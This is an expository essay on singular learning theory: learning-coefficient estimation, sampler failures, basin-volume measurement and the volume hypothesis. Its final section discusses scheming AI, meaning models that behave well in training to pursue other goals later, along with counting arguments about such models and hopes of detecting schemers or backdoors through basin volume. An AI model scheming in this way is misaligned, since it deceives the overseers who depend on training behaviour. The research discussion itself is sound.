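Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient k as the exponent in a small neighbourhood of one minimum, which avoids the infinite volumes in Dinh and colleagues' proof. They also show that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves k unchanged, so it is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Halving an already small tolerance adds k bits to the description length.

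Watanabe proved that the free energy of a degenerate minimum grows as

nL(w\*) + k ln n,

apart from smaller terms. A Bayesian learner therefore trades accuracy against the learning coefficient. Suppose one region of weights has k = ½ and another has k = 1 but a loss that is lower by 0.001. With 1,000 examples, the smaller coefficient is worth a factor of √1,000, or 32, and the lower loss a factor of e, or 2.7. Ignoring constants, the learner favours the simpler region by about 12 to 1. With 10,000 examples the factors are 100 and 22,000, and the learner favours the more accurate region by 220 to 1. Between regions with equal loss, the smaller coefficient eventually wins, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) refers to as internal model selection.

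Watanabe also showed that, for models that can represent the true distribution, the average test loss of Bayesian prediction exceeds the best possible value by about k/n. This links geometry directly to generalisation, but only for a learner that averages over the whole posterior and is tested on new inputs from the same source as the training data.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact values of k are known for very few models. Lau and colleagues estimate it by drawing weights near the trained ones with Langevin dynamics, the method that Bayesian influence functions also use. The samples follow a distribution proportional to

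exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w\*‖²), with β = 1/ln n,

and the estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss over the samples. Along a direction of curvature μ, and without the pull γ, the samples have variance 1/(nβμ). The average rise is half of μ times this variance, which is 1/(2nβ). Each curved direction therefore adds ½ to the estimate, however large or small its curvature.

With the pull towards w\*, a direction of curvature μ adds ½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ) to the count. With a million examples and γ = 100, a curvature of 0.0014 adds only ¼. For a quadratic loss, the total is half the number of well-determined directions, which software for Laplace error bars uses to choose a prior, and the estimate depends only on the Hessian's eigenvalues and the user's settings.

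The formula also assumes that w\* is a minimum. If the loss still has a slope s at w\* along a direction of curvature μ, the samples drift towards lower loss. Without the pull, that direction then adds ½ − nβs²/(2μ) to the estimate. With a million examples, a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 1, this contribution is −3.1, although a true coefficient is never negative.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimates on deep linear networks, which have no non-linear units and whose true coefficients are known from theory. The estimates matched the true values for models with up to 100 million weights. In an image classifier, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. The coefficient may therefore reflect the training settings, as sharpness does.

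In language models, researchers mostly use the coefficient to track how a model develops during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used it to mark stages in the training of small transformers, including the stage when they begin to learn patterns from the prompt (in-context learning). Researchers have also used versions restricted to single attention heads to distinguish heads with different roles. They have since applied the coefficient and related measures to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. These uses need only relative changes over training, so a constant bias is acceptable.

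The sampling has few guarantees. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that the usual convergence proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows too fast for the proofs to apply, and earlier theorems show that simple Langevin sampling can diverge.

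One study compared five samplers on networks with known coefficients. Each was accurate on average at some step size, but users of a real model don't know which step size that is. At the step sizes where plain Langevin sampling was closest to the truth, a large share of its runs diverged. In a small language model, plain Langevin sampling could return plausible but wrong values without warning. A version that rescales each weight's step, as the RMSProp optimiser does, worked over a wider range of step sizes and failed visibly when the step was too large. Plain Langevin sampling also underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate minima, though it was accurate at others.

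Sampling the basin can also fail in larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that standard sampling settings moved each weight of Pythia-1B by several times its own size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples described a different model. When a pull toward the original weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only that pull and gave no information about the basin.

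Ji and colleagues instead calculated the quadratic part of the estimate from the Fisher matrix, at 154 checkpoints and for all 144 attention heads and other components. They compared it with how much the model's ability to close nested brackets depended on each component. Changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in its importance, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the model. Two other measures of curvature were more specific to individual components.

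Comparing learning coefficients between architectures is even riskier. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), a network that had memorised its data had a lower estimated coefficient than a network with a different architecture that had generalised.

### Whether the true coefficient matters for real data

The learning coefficient describes the limit of unlimited data and vanishing loss. A direction with a curvature of 10⁻¹² counts as fully determined in that limit, but it has almost no effect until there are about 30 trillion examples.

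The blog post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that this gap is enormous even in a model that suits the theory. Its example is a network with 256 weights and smooth activations that learns to output zero for every input, for which singular learning theory gives a coefficient of 64. The post splits the network's output into increasingly complicated curves whose contributions to the loss shrink very quickly. With n examples, only curves that contribute more than about 1/n matter, and the post estimates that their number grows as (ln n)². It predicts that the measured coefficient grows at the same rate and reaches 64 only with an astronomically large amount of data. A sampling experiment in the post agreed with the predicted growth.

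The example is one small, artificial network, and the post offers no measurements to support its claim that messier models widen the gap, only an argument. The sampling estimates remain largely valid despite the criticism, since they still measure how the low-loss volume changes at the chosen scale, which is the relevant quantity for a finite dataset. But that volume depends on the widths of many nearly flat directions as well as on exact degeneracy. The post's example doesn't support using the Hessian instead, since every curvature is zero at its centre.

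### Measuring the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure a basin's volume as the probability that random initial weights fall in the region where the network behaves almost like the trained one. They define this region by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.01. Weighting the volume by the initial distribution keeps it finite. Their software picks many random directions, searches along each for the distance at which the divergence exceeds this limit, and combines the distances.

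Simple averaging over random directions greatly underestimates a basin's volume. Suppose half of a million directions have curvature 100 and the other half 0.01. A random direction mixes the two, so its curvature is about 50. Measured in units of √(2ε), nearly every sampled distance to the basin's edge is about 0.14, although the typical half-axis (the geometric mean) is 1. The volume estimate raises this distance to the power of a million, which makes it too small by a factor of about 10^850,000.

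Scherlis and Belrose therefore favour flat directions when they sample, and correct for this afterwards. In a small network, choosing the directions with the full Hessian hardly helped, but using only its diagonal helped a great deal. They suspect that the flattest directions at the trained weights don't quite line up with the directions in which the region extends furthest. With high probability, the method's estimate is a lower bound on the volume.

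For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability was 1 in 10^360,000,000, and it fell as training continued. Another experiment used an image classifier trained to do badly on a hidden set of images while fitting its ordinary training data. This "poisoned" network ended with a smaller volume than a normal one, as the theory predicts for a network that generalises worse.

Scherlis and Belrose's method for estimating basin volume has limitations in the same cases where the quadratic approximation fails. It counts only points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving the region, so it misses most of a long curved valley. The estimated volume also grew with the allowed divergence at the rate expected for a basin with no flat directions. Scherlis and Belrose attribute this to their choice of divergence or of prior. The sampling may also contribute,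 because a random direction almost always has some component along curved directions, which makes the distance to the region's edge grow with the square root of the allowed divergence.

### Whether training favours large basins

The volume hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why networks generalise. It combines the claim that solutions which generalise well fill most of the low-loss region with the claim that an optimiser is therefore likely to end in one.

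Experiments on the volume hypothesis seemed to conflict. Chiang and colleagues (2022) proposed it after finding that randomly guessed weights that fit the data generalised about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024) also guessed weights, using up to 32 training examples, but their networks did worse than trained ones. Later estimates with more data, using methods from molecular dynamics, supported the hypothesis.

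In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the possible networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. With more training data, gradient-based training generally had a smaller advantage over picking at random from the networks that fit the data perfectly, so the optimiser seems to matter most when data are scarce. However, these networks are tiny, and similar test accuracy doesn't show that training picks solutions in proportion to their volume.

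On a quadratic loss, gradient descent shrinks the spread of the weights fastest along sharp directions, and the resulting distribution doesn't match the Bayesian posterior. Mini-batch noise would correct this mismatch only if the noise were equally strong in all directions, which it isn't. Scherlis and Belrose therefore think the strict version of the hypothesis, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given basin is roughly proportional to the basin's volume.

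The starting point also affects which solution training reaches. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. From a = 3 and b = 0.1, it ends near a = 3.02 and b = 0.33, where the sharpness is 9.2, even though the same valley contains a solution with sharpness 2. Large steps would push the weights towards flatter solutions because sharper ones exceed the stability limit, not because flatter ones have more volume.

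### From large basins to aligned or scheming models

People have used basin arguments to reach opposite conclusions about alignment. The optimistic argument is that if solutions that generalise well fill most of the low-loss volume, a model that behaves well in training should behave well elsewhere. The pessimistic one is a counting argument, which Joe Carlsmith discusses in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A scheming model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve some other goal later. Many goals would give a model that reason, but few goals are the ones its developers want, so schemers should outnumber aligned models. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would predict that networks always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both.

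Their reply is a strong objection to counting alone, because training doesn't treat all functions equally. Pakman and colleagues cite evidence that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Suppose there are 1,000 unwanted goals for every wanted one. Together, the unwanted goals have about a thousandth of the wanted goal's volume if each takes 20 more bits to specify in the weights, but about 31 times its volume if each takes 5 more. Nobody has measured the difference in bits, so the reply doesn't show that schemers are rare. A scheming model might even take fewer bits to specify, if an easily specified goal leads it to work out good behaviour for itself.

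Direct measurement is far too imprecise to settle this. For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, a 0.1 per cent error in the number of zeros would change the odds by a factor of 10^360,000.

Even if we knew the volumes, we would still need to know which region training reaches. Developers fine-tune an assistant from a pretrained model, so training starts at one particular point in weight space and may be unable to reach even a region with an enormous volume. As with safety basins, width in random directions is weak evidence of where fine-tuning will take the weights.

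A basin's volume also may not show how a network will behave on inputs unlike its training data. In the earlier network f(x) = ux₁ + vx₂, with x₂ always 0 in training, the low-loss region includes every value of v, so its volume doesn't show what the network will output when x₂ is 1. Similarly, an aligned model and a scheming one could give the same answers throughout training and differ only when the scheming model has an opportunity that never arose in training. The experiments behind the volume hypothesis measured accuracy on ordinary test images, which come from the same source as the training data.

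Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming or backdoors, but they haven't tested this. The closest evidence is their poisoned classifier, whose extra complexity was visible on ordinary images, without access to the hidden set. However, the poisoned network's volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training. It became smaller only at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's performance on the hidden images was already getting much worse.
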